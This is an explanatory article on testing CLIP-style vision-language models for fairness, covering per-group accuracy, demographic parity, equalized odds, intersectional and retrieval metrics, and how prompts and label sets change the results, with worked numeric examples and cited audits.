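# Demographic parity, per-group accuracy and intersectional metrics in testing vision-language models for fairness

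## What does a CLIP-style model do, and how can it be tested group by group?

Vision-language models process images and text together. One family scores how well each of several sentences fits a given image. Its best-known member is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. "CLIP-style models" include CLIP and its many successors. A second family, generative vision-language models, takes an image and a question and writes an answer.

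Developers tend to summarize a CLIP-style model's performance by the share of test images it labels correctly. That share can be high even if the model does badly on photographs of older women, for example, or gives an insulting label mostly to people of one race. Fairness testing looks for such failures by sorting the test images into groups based on the people in them and scoring each group separately. Per-group accuracy measures how often the model labels a group's images correctly. The demographic parity gap measures how much more often the model gives a particular label to one group than to another. Intersectional metrics are the same measures computed for groups that combine attributes, such as gender and age.

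### Training on captions

CLIP learned from 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet, without anyone sorting the images into categories. For *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) searched for image-text pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, most of them words and article titles from the English Wikipedia. They kept up to 20,000 pairs per query to better balance common and rare subjects.

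A CLIP-style model has an image encoder, a neural network that turns a picture into a vector, which is a list of numbers (512 of them in one version of CLIP). It also has a text encoder, which turns a piece of text into a vector with the same number of entries. Both vectors are therefore in the same space, and the angle between them can measure how well the text fits the picture. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is calculated by scaling each vector to length 1, multiplying the two entry by entry, and adding up the products. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0.

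The angles are meaningless until training teaches the two encoders to match images with their captions. Each training step takes a batch of 32,768 image-caption pairs and computes the similarity of every image with every caption, which fills a square table of a little over a billion entries. Only the entries on the diagonal pair an image with its own caption. For each image, the model converts its row of the table into probabilities over the captions, and the penalty grows as the probability of the true caption shrinks. It then does the same for each caption, converting its column into probabilities over the images. The loss is the average of the two penalties, and training adjusts both encoders to reduce it. This moves matching pairs together in the space and mismatched pairs apart, which is why the method is called "contrastive".

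Radford and colleagues first trained a model to predict captions word by word, but it learned to recognise objects far more slowly than a model trained to match images with captions. Matching is easier, and it rewards the use of any cue that helps to tell captions apart. If captions on the web tend to mention hair in photographs of women and jobs in photographs of men, a model that learns this pattern will match captions better than one that doesn't.

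Later models are trained differently but still produce two encoders and a shared space. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) trained *SigLIP 2*, a model family from Google DeepMind, on 10 billion images. Their loss scores each image-caption pair separately, as a yes-or-no question of whether the two belong together, whereas CLIP's scores each caption relative to the others. They also filtered the training data to weaken associations with sensitive attributes.

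### From matching to classifying

A model that can match captions can also classify images, with no further training. This is zero-shot classification, and it goes as follows.

1. Write down the label set, the list of labels to choose from, and turn each label into a short text, or prompt. Radford and colleagues use "A photo of a {label}." as the default.
2. Run each prompt through the text encoder. The resulting vectors can be stored and reused for every image.
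3. Run the image through the image encoder.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between the image vector and each prompt vector.
5. Pick the label with the highest similarity.

To get probabilities as well as a winner, multiply each similarity by a scaling factor and apply the softmax function, which raises *e* to each scaled score and divides by the total:

p(label) = exp(100 × similarity of that label) / sum of exp(100 × similarity) over all labels

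CLIP learns this factor in training, and Radford and colleagues capped it at 100. The factor has to be large because the raw similarities are so close together. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) never saw a negative similarity when they used CLIP to grade image captions in *CLIPScore*, and the values were generally between about 0 and 0.4.

For example, a CLIP-style model might compare a photograph of a woman in a white coat with a stethoscope to three occupation labels. The similarities here are invented but realistic in size.

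| Label | Similarity | Times 100 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | 0.262 | 26.2 | 66% |
| nurse | 0.255 | 25.5 | 33% |
| teacher | 0.221 | 22.1 | 1% |

The model answers "doctor" because the photograph's cosine similarity to that label is 0.007 higher than to "nurse", a gap the softmax turns into odds of two to one. If "doctor" is removed from the label set, the photograph's similarity to "nurse" is still 0.255, but the probability of "nurse" rises to 97%, because the probabilities only compare the labels on offer. A photograph of a bicycle would also be labelled a nurse or a teacher. *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021), an audit by OpenAI staff, points out that developers can make up any class and the model will return some result. A fairness score for a CLIP-style model therefore applies only to the model with a particular label set and prompt wording.

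CLIP became famous for its accuracy at zero-shot classification. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories of object, it reached 76.2% without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images. The largest SigLIP 2 model reaches 85.0%. Both figures are overall accuracies on a test of objects, so they tell us little about how a model treats pictures of people.

### Where the models work, and two ways they do harm

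Search is the most direct use. An operator computes the image vectors in advance, so only the light text encoder has to run when a user types a query. *Beyond Text* (2026) describes a product search built this way that handles roughly 2,000 queries per second on ordinary processors. In *PinCLIP*, Beal, Wu and colleagues (2026) adapted the approach for the image-sharing site Pinterest, where it supplies vectors to the home feed, search and related-image suggestions.

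Tagging is like zero-shot classification, except that an image may receive several labels, typically all those that score above a threshold. Photo albums and search engines use these tags, as do the spoken descriptions that blind users rely on.

Filtering uses similarity scores to decide what to keep or discard. Some filters compare an image with a list of forbidden concepts. Others compare it with its own caption and discard the pair if the similarity is below a cut-off. The builders of several large public datasets chose their training data this way, with cut-offs between 0.243 and 0.3.

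CLIP-style encoders are also used inside larger systems, where users don't see them. The dominant design for language models that accept images attaches a pre-trained encoder, such as CLIP or SigLIP, to a text model, according to *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies two recent exceptions, Gemma-4 12B and Inkling-Small, which take in pixels directly.

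In all these uses, a model can work worse for some groups of people. A search may not find them, a description for a blind user may be wrong, or an album may file them under the wrong heading. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), a review that sorts the harms researchers have described, calls it a quality-of-service harm when a system underperforms for people of a particular gender, race or disability, among other identities.

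A model can also harm a group by attaching a label to its members more often than to other people, even if the label is accurate. Agarwal and colleagues ran CLIP on official photographs of members of the US Congress, using a list of labels that merged the tags of three commercial services, and counted every label whose probability passed a threshold. CLIP attached labels about hair and appearance, such as "brown hair", disproportionately to women, and "executive" and "doctor" disproportionately to men. Many of the hair labels were presumably true. Radford and colleagues report that CLIP told men from women with 100% accuracy on the same photographs, so a test of gender recognition alone would have missed these differences.

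Researchers call this second kind representational harm, because it concerns how a system portrays a group and so how others come to see it. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examines tests of image tagging systems and distinguishes several types. Among other types, performance-based tests check whether a system works equally well for each group, and distribution-based tests check whether groups receive the same mix of tags. Distribution-based tests assume that a different mix does harm even when every tag is correct.

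Katzman and colleagues argue against relying on a one-to-one pairing of tests and harms, though it is a decent first guess. When a system tags female doctors as nurses, the tag is an error that shows up in a performance test, but it is also a stereotype, and it changes the mix of tags that women receive. Katzman and colleagues conclude that nobody can infer from the choice of test which harm the tester had in mind, so the tester has to state it.

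OpenAI also tested CLIP in two ways on FairFace, a collection of face photographs balanced by age, gender and race, and got very different results. When choosing between male and female, zero-shot CLIP was right for between 95.9% and 98.0% of the faces in each of the seven race categories, a small spread. Agarwal and colleagues then gave it 10,000 FairFace images with a label set that mixed the race and gender categories with "animal", "gorilla", "thief" and other demeaning terms. CLIP assigned a non-human label to 14.4% of the Black faces, 5.5% of the White faces and none of the East Asian faces. It assigned crime-related labels to 16.5% of the male images and 9.8% of the female images.

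### A table of counts for each group

Testing a classifier group by group takes a set of images and three facts about each image. The field has a standard notation for them:

- **A** is the group the person belongs to. It comes from a protected attribute, a characteristic such as gender, age or race on which the tester wants to compare people.
- **Y** is the true label, the right answer for the image.
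- **Ŷ** (read "Y-hat") is the model's prediction.

Let Y = 1 if the person in the picture is a doctor and Y = 0 if not, and let Ŷ = 1 when the model scores the "doctor" prompt highest. The tester runs the model on 1,000 images, 200 of women and 800 of men, and counts the results. These numbers are also invented.

| Group (A) | True label (Y) | Model picks "doctor" (Ŷ = 1) | Model picks another label (Ŷ = 0) | Total |
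|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | doctor (1) | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Women | not a doctor (0) | 6 | 114 | 120 |
| Men | doctor (1) | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Men | not a doctor (0) | 40 | 360 | 400 |

Each group has four counts. For women, they are 60 true positives (doctors labeled as doctors), 20 false negatives (doctors the model missed), 6 false positives (non-doctors labeled as doctors) and 114 true negatives. Every metric in this field that compares decisions is a ratio of these counts, and the choice of ratio greatly affects how large the gap between groups appears. The model is right about 174 of the 200 women (87%) and 720 of the 800 men (90%), but it misses 25% of the female doctors and 10% of the male ones. It labels 33% of the women and 50% of the men as doctors, though part of that difference reflects the image set, in which 40% of the women and 50% of the men are doctors.

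With more than two labels, the tester makes such a table for each label. To test combinations of attributes, the tester defines A as a pair, such as gender and age band, which divides the same 1,000 images among more tables, with fewer images in each.

Real audits can often fill in only part of the table. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) tested three filters that detect pornographic or otherwise unsafe images, two of them built on CLIP. All the test images were safe, so Y was 0 throughout and every flag was a mistake. The two harms coincided, because the share of a group's images that a filter labeled unsafe was also the share it got wrong. One collection held 4,037 images of women and 7,069 of men. All three filters flagged images of women at a higher rate, and for one of the CLIP-based filters the difference was 17.9 percentage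 points. On 11,685 images without people, that filter made only one mistake. The audit could not measure how many unsafe images the filters miss, so it could fill in only the Y = 0 row for each group.

Some tests have no true label Y to compare against. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) audited CLIP as a filter for training data, which kept an image if its similarity to its caption passed 0.243. There is no correct answer about which web images deserve to be kept, so the audit compared how often each group's images passed. Among images with one detected face, images of men outnumbered images of women by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% after.

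Even the group, A, is usually a guess. Web photographs rarely come with information about who is in them, so the group is either a perceived label, assigned by someone looking at the picture, or the output of another model. Leu and colleagues used human annotations, while Hong and colleagues used software. When Amazon's face analysis tool supplied the gender, men's images passed the filter 3.8 percentage points more often than women's. When Hong and colleagues instead assigned gender by comparing CLIP's image vectors with those of a reference set of faces with self-reported gender, the difference was 2.7 points. The second count covers about half as many images, so some of the change may come from the images and some from the labelling.

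## What do the demographic parity gap and per-group accuracy measure, and when do they disagree?

Suppose we test a model on the label "doctor" using 1,000 photographs of men, 500 of whom are doctors, and 1,000 photographs of women, 200 of whom are doctors. A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom the label is true, so the base rates here are 50% for men and 20% for women. This invented example is enough to show how two reasonable fairness metrics can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

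### Selection rates and the demographic parity gap

The selection rate is the share of a group's images that receive the label, rightly or wrongly:

selection rate = (true positives + false positives) / all images in the group

In the notation of the field this is P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a), the probability that the model gives the label to an image from group a. The demographic parity gap compares the groups:

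demographic parity gap = highest selection rate − lowest selection rate

A model satisfies demographic parity when the gap is zero. Researchers also call this condition statistical parity, independence, group fairness or equal acceptance rate, according to the survey *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020).

A perfect classifier gives the label to the 500 male doctors, the 200 female doctors and nobody else. Its selection rates are 0.50 for men and 0.20 for women, so its demographic parity gap is 0.30, equal to the difference in base rates, even though it makes no mistakes.

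The demographic parity gap does not use the true label Y, so a tester can compute it even when nobody knows the right answers or none exist, as in filtering training data.

Most later work cites the formal definition of demographic parity from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. They allow any number of possible outcomes and measure the gap between two groups as half the sum of the absolute differences in the probability of each outcome. With a yes-or-no label, this is the difference in selection rates. They also point out that under exact parity, learning a person's outcome gives no clue to which of the two groups the person belongs to. That holds however the model reached its decision, so measuring parity also exposes a model that never receives the protected attribute but infers it from a correlated feature, such as hair length.

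Dwork and colleagues defined demographic parity largely to argue that it is inadequate. They proposed instead that a system should treat similar individuals similarly, which requires someone to specify how similar any two people are for each task. That is hard to do, and tests of CLIP-style models mostly use the group metrics.

### The ratio form and the four-fifths rule

Some testers use a ratio instead of a difference. They divide the lowest selection rate by the highest, so 1 means parity. For the perfect doctor classifier, the ratio is 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40.

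The difference and the ratio can give very different impressions when a label is rare. If a model gives a label to 2% of one group and 1% of another, the difference is one percentage point, but the ratio is 0.5. The ratio also depends on whether the tester counts the people who received the label or those who did not. In OpenAI's audit of CLIP on FairFace, 14.4% of Black faces and 5.5% of White faces received a non-human label, a ratio of 0.38. If the tester instead counts the faces that did not receive one, 85.6% and 94.5%, the ratio is 0.91. The difference is 8.9 points either way.

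The usual threshold for the ratio, 0.8, comes from American employment law. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against discrimination at work, and other agencies adopted guidelines on how employers select staff. Enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact" (EEOC, 2024). A smaller difference could still count as adverse impact if it was both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one might not if it rested on small numbers. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) describes how computer scientists turned the rule into a formal condition on classifiers.

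The four-fifths rule has now lost most of its official backing. The US Justice Department concluded that the guidelines containing it are unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. The federal personnel office, OPM, dates that opinion to June 9, 2026, and cited it when removing the guidelines from its own hiring regulations. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) reports that the EEOC approved a final rule in December rescinding the guidelines. The rescission passed 2–1 and covers the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. Before the vote, the National Law Review reported that the EEOC expected the change to take effect in January 2027 and said it would not alter how other agencies apply the guidelines.

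Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 has not changed, and it still lets workers challenge a selection method that screens out one group disproportionately without measuring what the job requires. EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how that law may apply to hiring tools that use AI. Burrows (2026), who chaired the commission when it began applying the law to such tools, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that it protects workers from unfair AI screening. A fairness test that uses 0.8 as its pass mark follows a convention that the agency most associated with it has dropped.

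### Accuracy, and the two ways of being wrong

The formula for per-group accuracy adds up the two kinds of correct answer:

per-group accuracy = (true positives + true negatives) / all images in the group

The accuracy gap is the highest per-group accuracy minus the lowest. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest per-group accuracy, and it is useful because the gap can be small even when the model has low accuracy for every group.

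Accuracy counts a doctor the model missed and a non-doctor it labelled "doctor" as the same kind of event. For the people in the pictures they may be very different, so Hardt and colleagues separated them. Their criteria use two rates:

true positive rate = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

false positive rate = false positives / (false positives + true negatives)

The true positive rate is the share of real doctors that the model finds. The false positive rate is the share of non-doctors that it labels "doctor". A model satisfies equalized odds if both rates are the same for every group. It satisfies equal opportunity if the true positive rates are the same, even if the false positive rates differ. Hardt and colleagues intended equal opportunity for cases in which Y = 1 is the good outcome. In their lending example, it requires that people who would repay a loan have the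 same chance of getting one, whichever group they are in. The equal opportunity gap is the largest difference in true positive rate between any two groups.

Unlike demographic parity, these conditions always allow a perfect classifier, which has a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 for every group. Hardt and colleagues consider this a main advantage because a developer can get closer to equalized odds by improving the model.

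### Four classifiers on the same photographs

The table shows four models that might label the 2,000 photographs. Each pair of figures gives the men first and the women second.

| Classifier | Selection rates | Demographic parity gap | Accuracies | True positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.50, 0.20 | 0.30 | 100%, 100% | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Parity, fewest errors | 0.35, 0.35 | 0 | 85%, 85% | 0.70, 1.00 |
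| Parity, women picked at random | 0.35, 0.35 | 0 | 85%, 59% | 0.70, 0.35 |
| Equalized odds | 0.50, 0.26 | 0.24 | 90%, 90% | 0.90, 0.90 |

The second classifier labels 350 people in each group as doctors and makes as few mistakes as it can within that limit. All 350 men it labels are doctors, but it misses the other 150 male doctors. It labels all 200 female doctors, along with 150 women who are not doctors. Each group has 150 errors and an accuracy of 85%, so the demographic parity gap and the accuracy gap are both zero. However, the classifier misses 30% of male doctors and no female doctors, which makes the equal opportunity gap 0.30. It also mislabels 19% of the women who aren't doctors and none of the men who aren't.

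The third classifier also labels 350 people in each group, but it chooses the women at random, so on average only 70 of the 350 women are doctors. Demographic parity holds exactly, but the labels for women are no better than chance. Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity permits a system to accept qualified people from one group and unqualified people from another, as long as the percentages match. They add that this can happen without ill intent when a developer has little training data for one group.

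It can also happen on purpose. Dwork and colleagues describe a firm that deliberately chooses unqualified members of a group so that it can later point to their failure. In a milder version, a firm whose auditors check that it interviews enough minority candidates takes less care to invite the best ones. *Machine learning fairness notions* also observes that parity is particularly easy to game. In both cases, accuracy within the group would expose the problem if there are trustworthy labels to compute it from.

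The fourth classifier finds 90% of the doctors in each group and mislabels 10% of the non-doctors in each group. It satisfies equalized odds and has no accuracy gap, but its demographic parity gap is 0.24. This is unavoidable. A group's selection rate is its base rate times the true positive rate, plus the rest of the group times the false positive rate. If both rates are the same for the two groups, subtracting one selection rate from the other leaves

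demographic parity gap = (true positive rate − false positive rate) × difference in base rates

if the true positive rate is the higher of the two. Here that is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. The gap can be zero only if the base rates are equal, or if the model labels doctors and non-doctors at the same rate, in which case its label carries no information. A better model has a larger gap.

Equalized odds doesn't guarantee equal accuracy either. If the false positive rate in both groups were 20% instead of 10%, accuracy would be 85% for men and 82% for women, because more of the women than the men are non-doctors, who can be misclassified as doctors.

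A user of the labels might also want "doctor" to be equally reliable whoever receives it. The fourth classifier fails here too, since 90% of the men it labels "doctor" are doctors, but only 69% of the women are. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, recount a theorem by the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova that no imperfect yes-or-no classifier can have both equalized odds and equally reliable labels when base rates differ.

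### How much accuracy does parity cost?

In the example, parity came with an error rate of 15% in each group. Zhao and Gordon proved that no training method can get round a cost of this sort. If a model satisfies demographic parity for two groups, then

error rate of group 1 + error rate of group 2 ≥ difference in base rates

The proof is short, and counts are enough to follow it. Within one group, the number of people the model labels is the true positives plus the false positives. The number of real doctors is the true positives plus the false negatives. Subtract one from the other, and the true positives cancel, leaving the false positives minus the false negatives. The model's total errors are the false positives *plus* the false negatives, which can't be smaller than that difference in either direction. Divide by the size of the group:

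error rate ≥ distance between the selection rate and the base rate

Under parity both groups have the same selection rate, s. The men's error rate is at least the distance from s to 0.50, and the women's is at least the distance from s to 0.20. Those two distances always add up to at least 0.30.

Under parity, at least one group must therefore have an error rate of at least half the difference in base rates. In the example that is 15%, so worst-group accuracy can't exceed 85%, which the second classifier achieves. Any s from 0.20 to 0.50 gives the same minimum of 300 errors in total, but the split between groups changes. At s = 0.20 the model with the fewest errors is perfect for women and misclassifies 30% of men, and at s = 0.50 the reverse is true.

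The bound does not depend on the relative size of the groups, so, as Zhao and Gordon point out, overall error can stay small even if the error for a minority is large. Suppose women are only 5% of the images. A developer who wants parity at the lowest overall error will set the selection rate at 0.50, and the model will classify every man correctly and misclassify about 30% of the women. Overall accuracy will be 98.5%.

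By the same arithmetic, allowing the selection rates to differ by 0.10 lowers the minimum sum of the two error rates to 0.20. When the base rates are equal, the minimum is zero, and a model can have both perfect accuracy and perfect parity.

At the other extreme, the label may be the protected attribute itself. CLIP distinguished men from women without error in photographs of members of Congress, so its demographic parity gap for the label "woman" was 1.00, the largest possible. Forcing parity on that label would require error rates for men and women that add up to at least 100%. A large parity gap is not a fault in this case, so a tester needs to establish which labels should be independent of group.

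### Matching the metric to the task

A zero-shot classifier can be given any label, so no single definition of fairness can suit all its uses. *Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision* (Ali, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2023) therefore sorts tasks for CLIP-style models by whether the labels concern people, whether people from a wide range of backgrounds would agree on how to label the images, and whether the purpose is to make decisions about individuals or to collect a varied set of pictures.

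The second question is whether the task is objective or subjective. For an objective task such as "wearing glasses", they ask for high performance in every group and equal true positive rates (equal opportunity). For a subjective task such as "criminal" against "innocent person", they ask for demographic parity, since they see less value in reproducing labels that people disagree on.

The third question separates independence from diversity. Independence means that a person's chance of selection doesn't depend on their group, which matters when the model is deciding something about them. Diversity means that each group supplies the same number of the selected images. As an example of diversity, Ali and colleagues describe someone choosing pictures of scientists for recruiting material, where leaving out a group could discourage its members from imagining themselves in the job. The table shows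 their scheme for labels that concern people.

| | Independence | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Objective label | Equal true positive rates | Equal numbers from each group among the correctly selected images |
| Subjective label | Equal selection rates (demographic parity) | Equal numbers from each group among all selected images |

Independence and diversity coincide when the groups are the same size, as in the doctor example, and otherwise they conflict. Suppose an archive has pictures of 800 men and 200 women, and a search returns 20 of them. Independence requires 16 men and 4 women, which is 2% of each group. Diversity requires 10 of each, which is 1.25% of the men and 5% of the women. Tests of image search use adapted formulas because only the top results count as selected. Ali and colleagues conclude that no model can satisfy all the metrics at once, and they criticize many proposed fixes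 for CLIP for picking a metric without defending the value judgment behind it.

The scheme is a sensible starting point, but the line between objective and subjective is hard to draw, as Ali and colleagues acknowledge. Annotators may agree with one another and still label images in a way that other people would reject. Ali and colleagues mention that Microsoft withdrew a service that inferred emotions from faces, partly because, the company said, there is no scientific consensus on what "emotions" are.

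Occupations are a harder case. Ali and colleagues ask for parity on "CEO" against "Secretary" and "doctor" against "nurse" when the dataset doesn't record people's actual professions. Here the reason for using parity is that the tester doesn't have the correct answer, not that none exists. The argument for parity is strongest when the picture is a cropped face. Nothing in it indicates the person's job, so a difference in selection rates between groups must come from the model's associations with how people look, whether or not those associations are statistically accurate. The argument is weaker for a photograph of someone at work, where a stethoscope or an operating theatre is real evidence of the person's job, and where real differences in who does the job will show up as a parity gap.

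Demographic parity is also not enough for a label like "criminal". A model that calls 15% of every group criminals has a demographic parity gap of zero. The gap only measures differences between groups, not whether the label should be used at all, so a tester also has to look at the selection rates.

### When base rates differ, and when they only seem to

The case against parity is simplest when the base rates are known and differ. Hardt and colleagues say that parity then often makes a model much less useful, since it rules out the ideal predictor, which "can hardly be considered discriminatory". In the doctor example, parity meant missing 300 male doctors, mislabelling 300 women as doctors, or a mix, such as 150 of each. If the label were a disease, these errors would be missed cases and false alarms.

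Dwork and colleagues give an example that shows a drawback of imposing parity and a drawback of omitting it. A lender shows good terms to people with high credit scores and poorer terms to people with low scores, and almost everyone in a minority group has a low score. If people with similar scores must be treated alike, parity forces the lender to treat nearly everybody alike, whatever their score, because low scorers outside the minority must see the good offer as often as the minority does. Without parity, a lender who dislikes the minority can replace the poorer offer with a hostile message. This drives away most of the minority and few other customers, even though people with similar scores still receive the same message.

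One argument for parity is that the recorded base rates may be wrong. The survey *Machine learning fairness notions* recommends parity where the label Y is unreliable because of flawed or biased measurement, but warns that parity is misleading where the true base rates differ. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 women in the test set are doctors, but the annotators labeled 100 of them as nurses. The recorded base rate is then 20% instead of 30%. A model that reproduces the annotators' labels exactly scores 100% accuracy for both groups, with an equal opportunity gap of zero. It actually misses a third of the female doctors, and the same labeling error affects every metric that uses Y.

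The demographic parity gap doesn't use Y, so it is 0.30 whatever the annotators wrote. That is enough to justify a closer look. But the metric doesn't show how large the gap should be, which here is 0.20, and a developer who reduced it to zero would introduce new errors.

In a second version of the reply, the labels are accurate but the base rates reflect an earlier injustice. Dwork and colleagues describe one philosophy behind affirmative action in which a measure of merit may miss potential that has not developed because of unequal access to resources. On that view, the strongest members of a disadvantaged group should be treated as comparable to the strongest members of the other group, even if their measured scores are lower. This argument is about how to distribute opportunities, such as school places and loans. It has less force when the task is to say what a photograph shows, since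 captioning a nurse as a doctor doesn't give anyone better access to medical school.

A tester can't tell from the counts alone which of these situations applies. All the metrics here are what Hardt and colleagues call "oblivious", meaning that they depend only on the group, the true label and the prediction. Hardt and colleagues showed that two situations that people would judge quite differently can produce identical figures. A base rate of 20% looks the same in the table whether it comes from the world, from the annotators, or from how the pictures were collected.

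Testers can often control the base rates. A lender must take the applicants who come, but someone building an image test can choose 500 doctors and 500 non-doctors from each group. The base rates are then equal, so any demographic parity gap must come from the model's errors. But errors don't always produce a gap, because non-doctors labeled as doctors can offset the doctors the model misses. Suppose the model finds 90% of the doctors in one group and mislabels 10% of the non-doctors, while in the other group the figures are 70% and 30%. It then labels half of each group as doctors, so the parity gap is zero even though its accuracy is 90% for the first group and 70% for the second.

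## How are the metrics computed for CLIP, and how much do the prompts change them?

A CLIP-style model needs written prompts to make predictions, so the prompts partly determine every count behind a fairness metric. Testers usually write two opposed prompts, a long list of labels, or a set of search queries. Each method has its own formula and can exaggerate or understate a gap in different ways.

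### Two opposed prompts

Ali and colleagues use pairs of labels such as "doctor" and "nurse", and the model gives each image the label with the higher similarity. The score is the demographic parity gap, which is the largest difference between any two groups in the share of images given one of the labels. The gap is the same whichever label is counted. There is only one difference to compute for two genders, but there are 21 for FairFace's seven race categories.

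With two prompts, the label depends on the sign of one number, the similarity to "doctor" minus the similarity to "nurse". The two similarities are so close that a slight rewording can change the sign for many images at once. Suppose the differences follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01, centered on 0.005 for men and −0.005 for women. The model then labels 69% of the men and 31% of the women as doctors, a gap of 0.38. If a new wording adds 0.02 to every difference, the model labels 99% of the men and 93% of the women as doctors, and the gap falls to 0.06. This happens because the model now labels nearly everyone a doctor, although the men's and women's scores are as far apart as before. A reader would need the selection rates as well as the gap to see this.

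### Many labels at once

With a longer label set, the model picks one label per image, and the tester computes a gap for every label. A common summary for two groups is the mean of those gaps:

mean gap = (1 / number of labels) × sum over labels k of | P(Ŷ = k | A = 1) − P(Ŷ = k | A = 0) |

*A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks* (Jung, Jang and Wang, 2024) gives this formula for FACET, a collection of 49,551 images of people sorted into 52 classes, mostly occupations.

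The mean gap can be tiny even when the model treats men and women very differently. Suppose a model labels 45% of men and 5% of women "carpenter", labels 5% of men and 45% of women "nurse", and gives each of the other 50 labels to men and women at the same rate. Two gaps are 0.40 and fifty are zero, so the mean is 0.80 / 52, or about 0.015. Adding labels that the model never uses also shrinks the mean. With 1,000 labels instead of 52, the same behavior would give a mean gap of 0.0008.

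The maximum gap, 0.40 here, doesn't have this problem, but it describes only one label. If a model spreads men evenly over ten occupations and women evenly over ten others, no man receives a label that a woman receives. But each of the twenty labels has a gap of 0.10, so the maximum gap is only a quarter of what it was for the carpenters and nurses. The measure from Dwork and colleagues, half the sum of the absolute gaps, is 1 in this case, its highest possible value.

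| Model | Mean gap | Maximum gap | Half the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two gaps of 0.40 | 0.015 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Twenty gaps of 0.10 | 0.038 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Half the sum is 1 when the groups share no labels and 0 when they receive every label at the same rate, however long the list is. It doesn't identify the labels responsible, so a tester should also list the largest gaps by name. With many labels and few images per label, the maximum gap may also be due to chance.

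Averaging signed gaps, which are positive when men receive the label more often and negative when women do, is worse still. When every image gets exactly one label, each group's selection rates add up to 1, so the signed gaps always add up to zero. Ali and colleagues criticize an earlier image search study for averaging signed results over many queries, because a search for "home-maker" that returns mostly women can cancel out a search for "technician" that returns mostly men. *Towards Reliable Assessments of Demographic Disparities in Multi-Label Image Classifiers* (Hall, Chern and colleagues, 2023) describes the same effect with accuracy. A model may recognize objects equally well overall in pictures of men and of women, but do badly on neckties when no man is present and on handbags when no woman is.

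Published figures don't always match the printed formula. The absolute gaps can't add up to more than 2, so their mean over 52 labels can't exceed 2/52, or 3.8 percentage points. Yet Jung and colleagues report values of about 11 to 12 for the unmodified models. Their text describes the metric as a gap in recall (the true positive rate), which can average 11 points. The figures are therefore most likely equal opportunity gaps labelled as demographic parity, in which case they aren't comparable with true demographic parity gaps. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeats the formula and the baseline figures, and describes the figures as gaps in how often the model predicts each class.

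### Image search

In a search, the model ranks all the images by their similarity to a query, and the top k count as selected. Because k is usually a small fraction of the collection, selection rates are tiny and so are the differences between them. Ali and colleagues therefore compare each group's share of the results with its share of the images left behind:

advantage of group i = (share of the top k in group i) − (share of the remaining images in group i)

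The retrieval gap is the largest difference in advantage between any two groups. It is zero when the selection rates are equal. Ali and colleagues say it ranges from 0 to 1, but with two groups the advantages are equal and opposite, so the formula as printed can reach 2.

A second family of metrics comes from recruitment. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, devised Skew@k to check the candidate lists that LinkedIn shows to recruiters:

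Skew@k for group a = ln (share of the top k in group a / desired share of group a)

A skew of zero means the group has its desired share. Because skew is a logarithm, twice the desired share (0.69) and half of it (−0.69) are equally far from zero. MaxSkew@k is the highest skew of any group and MinSkew@k is the lowest.

The tester chooses the desired share. *From Global to Local* (Ramos, Hirota and colleagues, 2025) uses each group's share of the test images, which corresponds to independence. *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (2023) uses equal shares for all groups, which corresponds to diversity. The table applies the formulas to three possible sets of 20 results from the previous section's archive of 800 men and 200 women.

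| Top 20 results | Difference in selection rates | Retrieval gap | MaxSkew, archive shares | MaxSkew, equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 men, 4 women | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 10 men, 10 women | 0.038 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0 |
| 19 men, 1 woman | 0.019 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.64 |

Different results count as fair under the two versions of MaxSkew, so a MaxSkew figure can't be interpreted without its desired shares. In the last row, women receive a quarter of their archive share, but MaxSkew is only 0.17 because it measures how far men exceed their 80% share, not how far women fall short. MinSkew would be −1.39. The problem grows with more groups. If a search returns six of FairFace's seven race categories in equal numbers and nobody from the seventh, MaxSkew against equal shares is ln(7/6), or 0.15, although the missing group's skew is minus infinity.

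Ali and colleagues avoid this by taking the largest absolute skew. Zhao and colleagues also include the absolute value in their formula, while Jung and colleagues leave it out, yet both papers report the same baseline scores. The two formulas would usually give different results, so at least one of them is probably not the formula used to compute the scores. The original definition, by Geyik and colleagues, has a similar mismatch. In their example, men make up 20% of the results against a desired 40%, and the skew is given as −0.3. That is the base-10 logarithm, but their formula uses the natural logarithm, which gives −0.69.

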